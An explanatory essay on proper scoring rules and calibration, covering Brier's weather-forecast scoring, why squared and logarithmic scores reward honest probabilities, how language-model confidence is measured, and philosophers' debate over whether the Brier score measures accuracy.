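# Proper scoring rules and calibration as tests of factual accuracy in forecasting and AI

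## What does it mean to score a claim against the world?

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a numerical score. It can be used to grade a claim such as "70% chance of rain", even though no single wet or dry day proves that claim right or wrong. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a speaker can expect the best score only by stating the probability they actually believe. Calibration is a separate notion, which describes how closely stated probabilities match how often claims given those probabilities turn out true. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit atmospheric scientists with much of the method, which researchers now also apply to AI language models.

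### Brier's problem

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to grade weather forecasts when Brier (1950), at the US Weather Bureau, addressed the question in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He worried that a forecaster who knows the grading system can work out which forecast will score best, often more easily than they can predict the weather. He called choosing a forecast this way "hedging" or "playing the system".

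Suppose it rains on three days in ten and the office scores forecasters by counting their correct yes-or-no forecasts. A forecaster who says "no rain" every day is right seven times in ten without considering the day's conditions. Even when he thinks there is a 40% chance of rain, "no rain" is still his best answer, so his forecast leaves out that estimate, which a farmer might have wanted to know.

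Brier's remedy was to have the forecaster state the probability and to grade that number directly. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong scores 1. (Brier added the squared difference for "rain" to the one for "no rain", so his own figures run from 0 to 2; those below are half of his.)

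He worked through ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, and found an average score of about 0.095. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart, and so gave the same probability each time, could have done no better than 0.21, by always saying 30%. Forecasting "no rain" with certainty every time would have scored 0.30, even though seven of the ten calls would have been correct. Ten forecasts are far too few to establish anyone's skill, but they show how the score penalizes false certainty.

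Brier appealed to experience to argue that honesty gets the best expected score. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, will soon find that he is fooling nobody but himself. Brier printed no formal proof, though a short one exists. The term "proper" came later, and Gneiting and Raftery say it apparently originated in a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

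By the time Brier published, one section of the Weather Bureau had used the score for several months on experimental six-hour forecasts of precipitation. Some of its forecasters objected at first. Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence. A nationwide programme of rain probabilities for the general public began later, in 1965, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*.

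In the meantime, forecasters had been using vague words to express probability. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, Stallard reported from the Bureau's Philadelphia office that some forecasters would use "chance" for a probability of 50%, while others might use it for less than 20%. Nobody can grade such a forecast without knowing which probability the forecaster meant.

### Forecast, outcome, label

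A probabilistic forecast is a claim together with a number for how likely the speaker thinks it is to be true. The claim can be about the past as well as the future. "I am 80% sure that this bridge opened in 1932" is a forecast because the speaker is uncertain and there is a fact that makes the claim true or false. That fact is the outcome. The label is the verdict, true or false, that someone records and enters into the scoring rule. The label usually matches the outcome, but when it doesn't, the score is still calculated from the label.

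Measuring calibration requires a series of forecasts. For two years from February 1963, the Philadelphia forecasters assigned probabilities to rain four times a day, and Stallard then compared the probabilities with the recorded weather. Among the forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead, they gave an 80% chance 35 times, and precipitation came 28 times, or exactly 80%, so these forecasts were perfectly calibrated. They gave a 90% chance 41 times, and precipitation came 34 times, or 83%, so these were a little overconfident. Stallard noted, however, that a forecaster could get excellent agreement by giving a probability near the long-run average every day, which would be of little use.

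### Where the label comes from

Labels come from sources at quite different distances from the fact.

A measured outcome is the label nearest to the world itself, but even it depends on a rule that somebody chose. For rain, the National Weather Service's *Product Guide* sets the threshold at 0.01 inch at any point in the forecast area, and a trace does not count. The choice of rule can matter a good deal. From September 1964 to January 1965, Stallard and his staff graded one set of forecasts twice. Using the gauge at the Philadelphia airport and the 0.01-inch threshold, they recorded precipitation 14% of the time and gave the forecasts a score of 0.09. Using ten stations between Baltimore and Newark and a threshold of 0.05 inch or more than an hour's duration, they recorded precipitation 22% of the time and gave the forecasts a score of 0.06.

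The average forecast was 17% in both cases. The forecasters had overstated the chance of rain by the first label and understated it by the second, though neither the forecasts nor the weather had changed. With ten stations, the outcome can be a fraction, such as rain at four of them, which is often closer to an intermediate forecast than a yes or no is. The better score therefore does not mean that the forecasters knew more about the ten stations than about the airport.

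Checking a claim against a reference answer is a less direct test. Someone has looked up or worked out the answer beforehand and written it into a key, and a grader compares the speaker's answer with the key. Most tests of language models work this way. The key may contain mistakes, and the grader needs a rule for deciding whether two answers match. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested models on four sets of questions, including the trivia collection TriviaQA. Their default rule standardizes the wording, then accepts an answer if it equals a reference answer or if either one contains the other. Under such a rule, "New York" would pass where the key has "York". Requiring an exact match would fix that error but would wrongly reject "the city of York". Kim and Kang found that the choice of rule could, in some settings, change which of two measures of confidence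 looked better.

Often there is no answer key, as with a paragraph of medical advice or a summary of a long document. An expert or a second AI model may then judge the answer. How reliably the verdict reflects the facts depends on how the judge reached it. It is close to a reference answer if an expert checked a dosage against the manufacturer's data, but not if the expert went by whether the paragraph sounded right. The judge may also be assessing something other than truth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a form of training in which an AI evaluator judges another model's answers by a written "constitution", a set of rules about desirable behaviour. An answer can satisfy many such rules and still be false.

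A rater's approval is the measure furthest from the fact. A person rates an answer or picks the better of two. Developers who train on these judgements rely on the assumption, spelled out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, that human raters recognise good performance. Approval is a fair proxy for accuracy when they do, but raters may fail to recognise it if the subject is difficult or the wrong answer is more pleasant to read, and the label then records what they liked.

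A label has an external referent if a fact outside the raters' opinion decides whether the claim is true. One test for these labels is to imagine that the fact had been different while everyone's impressions stayed the same. The gauge reading would change, so a measured outcome counts as an external referent. The answer key would change if its compilers had consulted the fact and not each other, so a sound reference answer counts indirectly. The expert's verdict would change only if the expert had checked the fact, so a verdict counts only to the extent that the checking was sound. The raters' approval would not change, so approval alone does not count.

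The difference between scoring a claim by raters' approval and scoring it against the world is a matter of degree, because some raters check more than others. If a rater looks up every date before approving an answer, the approval is something like an expert's verdict. Some claims are also about approval itself. If a company forecasts that 60% of readers will prefer its new chatbot, the readers' preferences are the outcome against which the forecast is scored.

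### How a language model expresses a probability

A weather forecaster states a probability, but a language model's confidence can be estimated in several ways, which may give different numbers. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 of these methods and sorts them into three kinds.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one, so a researcher with access to these word probabilities can calculate how probable the model made its own answer. Multiplying them would make long answers look improbable merely for being long, so Kim and Kang take the geometric mean instead. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is the square root of that, 0.6. But this measures the probability of one wording, and a model may assign a high probability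 to a fact while dividing it among several ways of stating it.

Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading the probability the model assigns to the token for "true". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses this variant alongside the other kinds.

Stated confidence is simpler because the model just writes a probability in its answer. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses a prompt that repeats the question and the model's full response, followed by "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?" The model must reply with a number from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100. This works with any model that can follow an instruction, and it is the closest equivalent to what Brier asked of his forecasters. But the number is also generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties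 it to the word probabilities.

The remaining method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common answer turns up in 6 of 10 attempts, so the confidence is 0.6. Someone must again decide when two answers are the same, since an exact string comparison would count two phrasings of one answer as a disagreement. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives a practical reason for the method's popularity, which is that anyone can repeat a question, while companies that sell access to a model may not reveal its word probabilities. The method measures consistency, so a model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it in every attempt and receive full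 confidence.

Kim and Kang's main experiment shows how much a model's measured confidence depends on the way it is measured. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations in all. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its label fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured the word probabilities. The average word probability of the answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations, this change alone reversed whether the word probabilities or the stated confidence was better calibrated. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. These models are small by current standards, but the shift also appeared in four larger ones, the largest with 72 billion parameters.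 A report that "the model was 73% confident" is therefore incomplete without the method and the prompt.

### What training has to do with it

Scores can also shape a speaker, and developers train language models in stages that use different labels.

In pretraining, developers run a vast amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the word that comes next. Training scores each prediction against what the writer wrote, so a popular error counts as correct if the writer made it.

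In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a procedure gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a math problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, calls this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

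In training on human preferences, people judge the model's answers and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The reward model then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, so the reward is ultimately based on raters' approval.

A good score does not by itself show that a speaker is accurate about the world. A strictly proper scoring rule favours the speaker who gives an honest probability that the label will be "true", whatever the source of the label. If the label comes from a rain gauge, that is very nearly the probability of rain. If it comes from a rater, it is the probability of pleasing the rater, and a speaker could score very well by understanding only raters. Even with a sound label, a good score may reflect an easy place to forecast. In a desert where it rains on two days in a hundred, a forecaster who says 2% every morning will average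 about 0.02, much better than the 0.09 in Philadelphia, while knowing nothing about tomorrow beyond the climate. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations.

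## Why does a proper scoring rule reward the honest probability?

A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow cannot know what Brier score she will get, but she can calculate her expected score by weighting the score for a wet day by 0.7 and the score for a dry day by 0.3. If she reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.5, she will score 0.25 whatever the weather. If she reports 1, her expected score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

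A little algebra shows that 0.7 beats every other report too. Write *q* for her belief and *p* for her report. Her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Her report *p* doesn't affect *q*(1 − *q*), which depends only on how uncertain she is. The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. So whatever she believes, she gets the best expected score only by reporting that belief, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. A rule is merely proper if another report can match the honest report's expected score but none can beat it.

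The proof uses her own expectation, so it holds even if she is badly mistaken about the weather. The same algebra works if *q* is instead the frequency with which it actually rains on days like this one. If that frequency is 70%, a forecaster gets the lowest average score over many such days by saying 0.7. The score therefore gives her a reason both to report what she believes and to make that belief more accurate. If she finds a way to split these days into two equal groups, one with rain 90% of the time and the other with rain 50% of the time, and forecasts accordingly, her expected score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25.

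### Why not just measure the error?

Squaring the error matters because absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, rewards exaggeration. Under absolute error, a 0.7 forecast of rain scores 0.3 on a wet day and 0.7 on a dry one, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42 if she reports 0.7, but 0.30 if she reports 1, which is the best she can do. To minimize her expected score, she would report 1 whenever she thought rain more likely than not and 0 whenever she thought it less likely. If she thought the chance was exactly 0.5, every report would have the same expected score.

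Suppose she raises her report by 0.01. Under absolute error, this lowers her penalty by 0.01 if it rains and raises it by 0.01 if it does not. Since she thinks rain is more likely than not, raising her report lowers her expected penalty all the way up to 1. Under the Brier score, the reduction is proportional to 1 − *p* and the increase to *p*, where *p* is her report, so the reduction shrinks and the increase grows as *p* nears 1. If she believes the probability of rain is *q*, the two balance in expectation when *q*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*)*p*, which happens only at *p* = *q*.

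The logarithmic score also rewards the honest report. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a report of 0.7 scores −ln 0.7 = 0.357 if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 if it stays dry. If 0.7 is the forecaster's honest probability, reporting it gives an expected score of 0.611, while reporting 0.9 gives a worse expected score of 0.765. Raising a report *p* slightly lowers the score in proportion to 1/*p* if it rains and raises it in proportion to 1/(1 − *p*) if it stays dry. Weighted by the forecaster's honest probabilities of rain and dry weather, these changes balance only when *p* is the honest probability of rain.

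Expected scores for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% (lower is better):

| Report | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Brier wanted to replace the practice of counting wrong calls, a rule that Gneiting and Raftery classify as proper but not strictly proper. Suppose any report above 0.5 counts as a call of "rain". A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects to be wrong 30% of the time whether she writes 0.51 or 0.99. Her honest report of 0.7 gets the best expected score, but so does any other report above 0.5.

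### One picture for all proper scores

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they all share the same basic geometry, which the Brier score illustrates. On a graph of the expected Brier score against the actual probability of rain, *q*, a fixed report of 0.7 gives a straight line that falls from 0.49 at *q* = 0 to 0.09 at *q* = 1. Every other report has its own line. An honest forecaster's expected score is *q*(1 − *q*), a curve that rises from zero at both ends to 0.25 in the middle. The line for 0.7 touches this curve at *q* = 0.7, at a height of 0.21, and lies above it everywhere else. A forecaster who reports 0.7 while believing something else therefore expects a worse (higher) score than an honest report would give, and the difference is the gap between the line and the curve.

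The construction also runs backwards. Draw any dome that curves at every point, and let the score for a report *p* be the two ends of the line that touches the dome at *p*. If *H*(*p*) is the height of the dome there and *H*′(*p*) its slope, the scores are

score if the event happens = *H*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*H*′(*p*)

score if it does not = *H*(*p*) − *p* *H*′(*p*)

The dome *H*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*) has slope 1 − 2*p* and gives the Brier score, with a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. The dome for the logarithmic score is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is Shannon entropy. If part of a dome is straight, the rule is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports along that part share the same tangent line. The dome for counting wrong calls has two straight sides, so reports of 0.51 and 0.99 score equally well.

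Mathematicians usually reverse the sign of the scores so that higher is better, which turns the dome into a bowl. By the theorem, a scoring rule is then strictly proper exactly when the honest forecaster's expected reward is a strictly convex function of her belief (a bowl with no straight stretches) and the scores come from the lines that touch it. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general characterisation in 1956 for questions with a finite number of possible answers, Hendrickson and Buehler extended it in 1971 to a class of distributions over numbers, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it. Also in 1971, Savage made proper scores a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery later made his version of the theorem rigorous. Their theorem allows an infinite penalty only when an event happens that the forecaster had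 called impossible.

The gap between line and dome differs from rule to rule. For the Brier score it is the squared distance (*p* − *q*)². For the logarithmic score it is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A forecaster who believes 0.7 loses 0.04 in expected Brier score by saying either 0.5 or 0.9. In logarithmic score she loses 0.082 by saying 0.5 and 0.154 by saying 0.9, so overstating her confidence costs nearly twice as much as understating it by the same amount. The Brier score is special in this respect. Savage showed that if the penalty for believing *q* and saying *p* always equals the penalty for believing *p* and saying *q*, then on yes-or-no questions it has to be the squared distance, up to a change of scale.

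### Scores as averages of bets

People usually want a probability to help them make a decision. In 1989, Schervish showed that every proper score for yes-or-no questions can be read as a tally of the results of such decisions.

Suppose a ticket costs *t* dollars and pays one dollar if it rains. A person who acts on the forecast *p* buys the ticket whenever *t* is less than *p*. If she doesn't buy and it rains, she misses a gain of 1 − *t*. If she buys and it stays dry, she loses *t*. Now suppose the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On a wet day, she misses a gain only when the ticket is priced above *p*, and her average missed gain across all prices is (1 − *p*)²/2. On a dry day, she loses money only when the ticket is priced below *p*, and her average loss across all prices is *p*²/2. Each is half the Brier score for that outcome. For example, a person acting on a 70%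 forecast loses an average of $0.245 on a dry day, which is half the forecast's Brier score of 0.49.

Other rules weight the prices differently. For the logarithmic score, as Gneiting and Raftery report, a price of *t* has the weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is 4 at a price of 0.50, about 101 at 0.99, and grows without limit as the price approaches 0 or 1. By Schervish's theorem, every proper score that meets a mild continuity condition comes from some choice of weights. A score is strictly proper if every interval of prices, however short, has some weight.

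If a ticket pays $1 when it rains, a forecaster's reported probability can be treated as a commitment to buy at any price below it. A forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely does best to buy when the ticket costs less than 70 cents and to decline otherwise. An honest report makes her do this at every price, so no other report can do better on average. If she reports 90% instead, she must also buy tickets priced between 70 and 90 cents, which she thinks are worth only 70. Her expected loss on these tickets, averaged over all prices from $0 to $1, is $0.02, and doubling that figure gives the 0.04 she loses in expected Brier score. If no ticket were ever priced in that range, the false report would cost her nothing, so a strictly proper rule must give weight to every range of prices.

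A ticket can represent any choice between two actions. A fruit grower who can protect an orchard from frost for $20,000, and would otherwise lose a crop worth $100,000, should protect it when the chance of frost is above 20%, so the relevant ticket price is 0.20. Levinstein, a philosopher, uses the theorem to explain the value of accuracy. A rational agent who does not yet know which decisions a belief will guide can average over the possible ones, and the resulting expected loss is a proper score. Engineers can also choose the weights first and derive the scoring rule from them. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) build rewards for language models this way in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Some of these rewards penalise slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, while others do the reverse.

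### Does it matter which rule one picks?

A forecaster should report the probability she believes, whichever strictly proper rule is used. The choice of rule still matters when comparing forecasters, because real forecasters all miss the right probability and different rules penalize those errors differently.

Proper scoring rules differ in whether they count the probabilities given to outcomes that did not happen. Suppose two forecasters each give rain a 50% chance. The first gives the remaining 50% to snow, while the second splits it evenly between snow and dry weather. If it rains, their logarithmic scores are equal, because that score depends only on the probability given to what happened. Statisticians call such a rule local. For questions with several possible answers, the usual form of the Brier score, like Brier's own, adds up the squared errors for all of them, so the first forecaster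 scores 0.5 and the second 0.375. This difference between the rules disappears for yes-or-no questions, where the probability of "yes" determines that of "no".

Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusion should be judged only by the probability it gave to the truth. He proved that, under regularity conditions, the only proper scores that are local in this sense are the logarithm and trivial variants of it. Gneiting and Raftery consider his argument open to debate, since atmospheric scientists have wanted credit for near misses. If the temperature reaches 20 degrees, a forecaster who gave 20% to that value and 80% to 21 degrees has done better, for most purposes, than one who gave the 80% to 30 degrees. The logarithm and the summed Brier score rate the two forecasts equally, but the continuous ranked probability score, which is also proper, favors the first. It adds up the Brier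 score for "the temperature will be at most *y*" over every possible *y*, which gives a penalty of 0.64 for the near miss and 6.4 for the far one.

The rules also differ in how bad a score can get. A Brier score on a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 1. When an event happens, the logarithmic score is 4.6 if the forecaster gave it a 1% chance, 13.8 if she gave it one in a million, and infinite if she called it impossible. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, considers this unbounded penalty a defect for teaching. He was designing an online program that lets people practise on thousands of questions and shows them points after each. He argues that someone who can never recover from one terrible answer may lose the will to continue, and that a comparison between two people should depend on many predictions, not on the worst one or two. An organiser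 could keep the logarithmic score finite by accepting only probabilities from 1% to 99%, but then a forecaster who believed the chance was one in a thousand could not report that belief.

The infinite penalty has some justification, however. A gambler who always bets her whole fortune at even odds, dividing it between "yes" and "no" in proportion to her probabilities, multiplies it by 2*p* each time, where *p* is the probability she gave to what happened. The sum of her logarithmic scores then tracks how her fortune grows or shrinks. If she ever bets nothing on the side that wins, she loses everything and cannot win it back.

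These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose 99 of 100 events happen. Ann gives each event a probability of 0.999999, and Ben gives each 0.9. The right probability for the set would have been 0.99.

| | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (0.999999) | 0.010 | 0.138 |
| Ben (0.9) | 0.018 | 0.127 |

Ann has the better Brier score and Ben the better logarithmic score because the two rules weight ticket prices differently. Both would buy every ticket priced below 90 cents, so their decisions differ only above that. Ann is right to buy between 90 and 99 cents, because 99 tickets in 100 pay out, but wrong to buy above 99 cents. The Brier score weights all prices equally, so the nine cents where she is right count for far more than the one cent where she is wrong. The logarithmic score gives that last cent, up to Ann's own figure, almost four times the weight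 of the other nine. Which ranking to trust depends on how the forecasts will be used. Ben's caution would hurt someone deciding every day whether to carry on with routine work, while Ann's near-certainty would ruin an insurer who sold cover at a millionth of the sum insured.

Ben's victory rests on little evidence, because nearly all of Ann's logarithmic score comes from the single event that failed. Had that event happened too, she would have beaten him easily on both scores. If each event really has a 99% chance, all 100 will happen about 37% of the time.

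The Brier score has the opposite weakness with rare events. Suppose the true chance that a dam fails in a given year is 0.001 and an engineer reports 0.00001, which is a hundred times too low. Her error adds (0.00099)², or about one millionth, to her expected Brier penalty, as much as saying 0.50099 about a fair coin would add. An honest, well-informed engineer would expect a penalty of 0.001, so the error raises it by only a tenth of one per cent. The same error adds 0.0036 to the expected logarithmic penalty, which is 0.0079 for the honest report, an increase of almost half. On a mixed list of questions, an error of this kind would have almost no effect on the average Brier score. Under either rule, though, the error can take a long time to show, because the engineer who said 0.00001 scores slightly better than the honest one until a dam breaks.

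### Closeness to the truth

A strictly proper score gives people a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but it does not necessarily measure how close those beliefs are to the truth. In *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, Lewis and Fallis (2021) illustrate this with a rule that adds up squared errors over all of a person's beliefs, but gives a weight of one to the belief that squirrels eat nuts and a weight of one millionth to each of the others. They say this rule is hopeless as a measure of overall accuracy, even though it is strictly proper.

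Philosophers care about this question because some of them want to derive the laws of probability from the accuracy of credences, or degrees of belief. The older defence of those laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but losing money is a practical problem and not obviously a fault in one's beliefs. James M. Joyce offered a defence based on accuracy in 1998, and Richard Pettigrew has since developed it at book length. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will not. These add up to 1.2, so they break the laws. Her summed squared error is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it does not. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, it would have been 0.32 or 0.72. She would have been closer to the truth in either case, and she could have worked this out before knowing whether it would rain. For any credences that break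 the laws, some set that obeys them is more accurate whatever happens. No alternative is more accurate whatever happens than a set that obeys the laws.

Lewis and Fallis credit Predd and colleagues with the general proof, which covers every strictly proper measure that is continuous and adds up errors belief by belief. Greaves and Wallace also proved, assuming only strict propriety, that a person who wants the lowest expected inaccuracy should respond to evidence by conditionalizing. This means setting the credence of whatever the evidence rules out to zero and scaling up the rest in proportion.

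A measure of accuracy should be strictly proper, Lewis and Fallis explain, because otherwise the pursuit of accuracy would make beliefs unstable. Someone who measured inaccuracy by absolute error and believed in rain to degree 0.7 would expect to become more accurate by moving to 1, even without new evidence. Not everyone accepts this argument. Blackwell and Drucker point out that a person who discovers a past mistake in her own reasoning ought to change her credences without new evidence. Even those who accept the argument have not agreed on one measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions that only the Brier score satisfies and another that allows every continuous, additive, strictly proper rule.

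In 2016 Fallis and Lewis criticized the Brier score, the favoured measure of accuracy. Their later paper illustrates the objection with a murder case. Tom, Dick and Harry are the only suspects, and Tom did it. A detective starts with credences of 1/7 in Tom's guilt, 3/7 in Dick's and 3/7 in Harry's. Her summed Brier score is (6/7)² + (3/7)² + (3/7)² = 1.102. Then she finds proof that Harry is innocent, but learns nothing else about Tom or Dick. She conditionalizes to credences of 1/4, 3/4 and 0, and her score becomes (3/4)² + (3/4)² = 1.125. Lower Brier scores are better, so her score has worsened even though she has ruled out a falsehood and raised her credence in the truth.

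If she starts with ten innocent suspects, each three times as plausible as Tom, the culprit, and clears them one by one, her Brier score worsens from 1.030 to 1.055 when five are left and 1.125 when one is left. It drops to zero only when she clears the last. Lewis and Fallis hold that science works largely by eliminating false hypotheses, so a measure that gets worse when one is eliminated cannot be measuring accuracy. The logarithmic score improves with every suspect cleared, because it depends only on the credence in Tom's guilt, which rises each time. But this simple version does not support Joyce's argument. The version that does adds a penalty for each false hypothesis, and it too can get worse after an elimination. When credences of 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13 become 1/7, 6/7 and 0, it worsens from 3.80 to 3.89. Lewis and Fallis conclude that none of the standard measures can justify both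 the laws of probability and conditionalizing.

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson argue in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (2024) that such cases are common in the history of science. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found none. The result ruled out a stationary ether, but it left open whether the Earth drags the ether along or there is no ether, which is the truth. If a physicist of the time had credences of 0.48 in a stationary ether, 0.48 in a dragged ether and 0.04 in no ether, learning the result would have worsened his summed Brier score from 1.38 to 1.69. These credences are the philosophers' guesses, but the score still gets worse under large changes to them.

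One of their examples fails because of a rounding error. It is meant to show that the trouble can arise even when no one ends up nearly certain of a falsehood. In the example, a scientist gives a credence of only 0.05 to vaccination causing autism, then rules it out. They report that her score rises from 0.555 to 0.562, but they rounded her new credences to 0.47 and 0.53 before squaring. Without the rounding, the score falls slightly, to 0.554. An example in a note, with eleven hypotheses, makes the same point correctly, though the score rises only from 0.90905 to 0.90907.

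Defenders of the Brier score can correctly answer that the detective did nothing wrong and was merely unlucky. Before she looks into Harry's alibi, she expects the investigation to improve her score from 0.612 to 0.214, averaging over everything she might find. It makes her score worse only if Tom is guilty, and she gives that a one in seven chance. But Dunn (2018), who defends a form of the Brier score, concedes in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* that this answer doesn't address the objection. Knowing that Tom did it, we can still ask whether she came closer to the truth, and a measure of accuracy should get that right.

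Dunn replies that clearing a suspect can be misleading after all. He imagines someone with a credence of 0.2 in a claim A and about 0.8 in each of two others, B and C, where all three are true. She learns that A is true, and because her credences in the three claims are linked, those in B and C fall to 0.03. Her credence that all three are true rises from 0.003 to 0.016, so her logarithmic score improves, but she now has a low credence in two truths instead of one. Some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others, and evidence can move a person from a closer one to a more distant one. Lewis and Fallis agree but say this doesn't affect the murder example, since Dick is no closer to being Tom than Harry is.

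Dunn answers that case differently, arguing that the detective really is less accurate because credence that was spread over two innocent men is now concentrated on one. Lewis and Fallis grant that this concentration may count against her, and agree that she would be worse off if she had moved to 1/7, 6/7 and 0. But her credence in Tom's guilt grew by the same factor as her credence in Dick's, and they see no reason why the concentration should outweigh that. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, also defends the Brier score and calls their conclusions "somewhat hasty".

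Dunn proposes giving extra weight to the basic claims from which the hypotheses are built, so that a half-right hypothesis earns some credit. Lewis and colleagues tried this on their historical cases. Semmelweis showed in the 1840s that doctors carried childbed fever on their hands, but he wrongly blamed particles from corpses. With all the weight on the basic claims, his score improves from 3.264 to 1.960. The method fails for Foucault's experiment of 1850, which refuted Newton's particle theory of light in favour of Huygens's wave theory. Both theories are half right by modern standards, so switching from one to the other earns no credit, and the score worsens from 1.312 to 1.904.

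Suppose the detective is offered a ticket on each suspect that pays one dollar if he is guilty, at a price drawn at random. Her average regret rises from 55.1 cents before the proof about Harry to 56.3 cents after it, because she will now pay up to 75 cents for a worthless ticket on Dick. The worse score correctly records what her beliefs would cost her if she acted on them in this way. The two sides dispute whether that cost is the same thing as distance from the truth, and neither answer follows from the mathematics of proper scores.

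The dispute can arise only when a question has three or more possible answers. A speaker who has correctly ruled out one of them may then get a worse Brier score on that question than a speaker who knows less. This cannot happen with a single yes-or-no claim, because ruling out the false answer leaves only the true one, and every strictly proper score improves whenever the probability given to the true answer goes up.

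## What does good calibration show, and what does it hide?

Stallard tested the Philadelphia forecasters' calibration by checking how often it rained when they had given each probability. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, plots such frequencies against the forecasts over a long run of days. If the points lie on the diagonal, the forecaster is well calibrated.

The procedure does not require knowing the "true" chance of rain on a given day. Dawid doubted that such a chance had much practical meaning, since forecasters would probably disagree about which past days were identical to tomorrow in every relevant respect. Like Stallard, he recognized that a forecaster can pass the test by forecasting the long-run frequency of rain every day.

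### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate calibration from the other components of a Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain for each of 100 days. On 50 of them she says 0.8, and it rains on 35. On the other 50 she says 0.2, and it rains on 15. Overall it rains on half the days.

Her miscalibration is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days when she gave it. It rained on 70% of the days when she forecast 0.8 and 30% of the days when she forecast 0.2, so both gaps are 0.1 and her miscalibration is 0.01. Her discrimination is the average squared gap between those two frequencies and the overall frequency of 50%. Both gaps are 0.2, so her discrimination is 0.04. The remaining part depends only on the weather and equals *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the overall frequency of rain,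 which gives 0.25 here.

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty = 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22

Scoring the days one by one gives the same answer. Her forecast favored the correct outcome on 70 days, for a penalty of 0.04 each, and the wrong outcome on 30, for a penalty of 0.64 each.

The split comes from averaging the squared errors over days with the same forecast *p*. If it rains with frequency *m* on those days, the average is (*p* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*). For her 0.8 days that is 0.01 + 0.21. She would have scored 0.21 on those days by saying 0.7, which is lower than 0.25 by exactly her discrimination, because she has sorted the days into a wetter group and a drier one.

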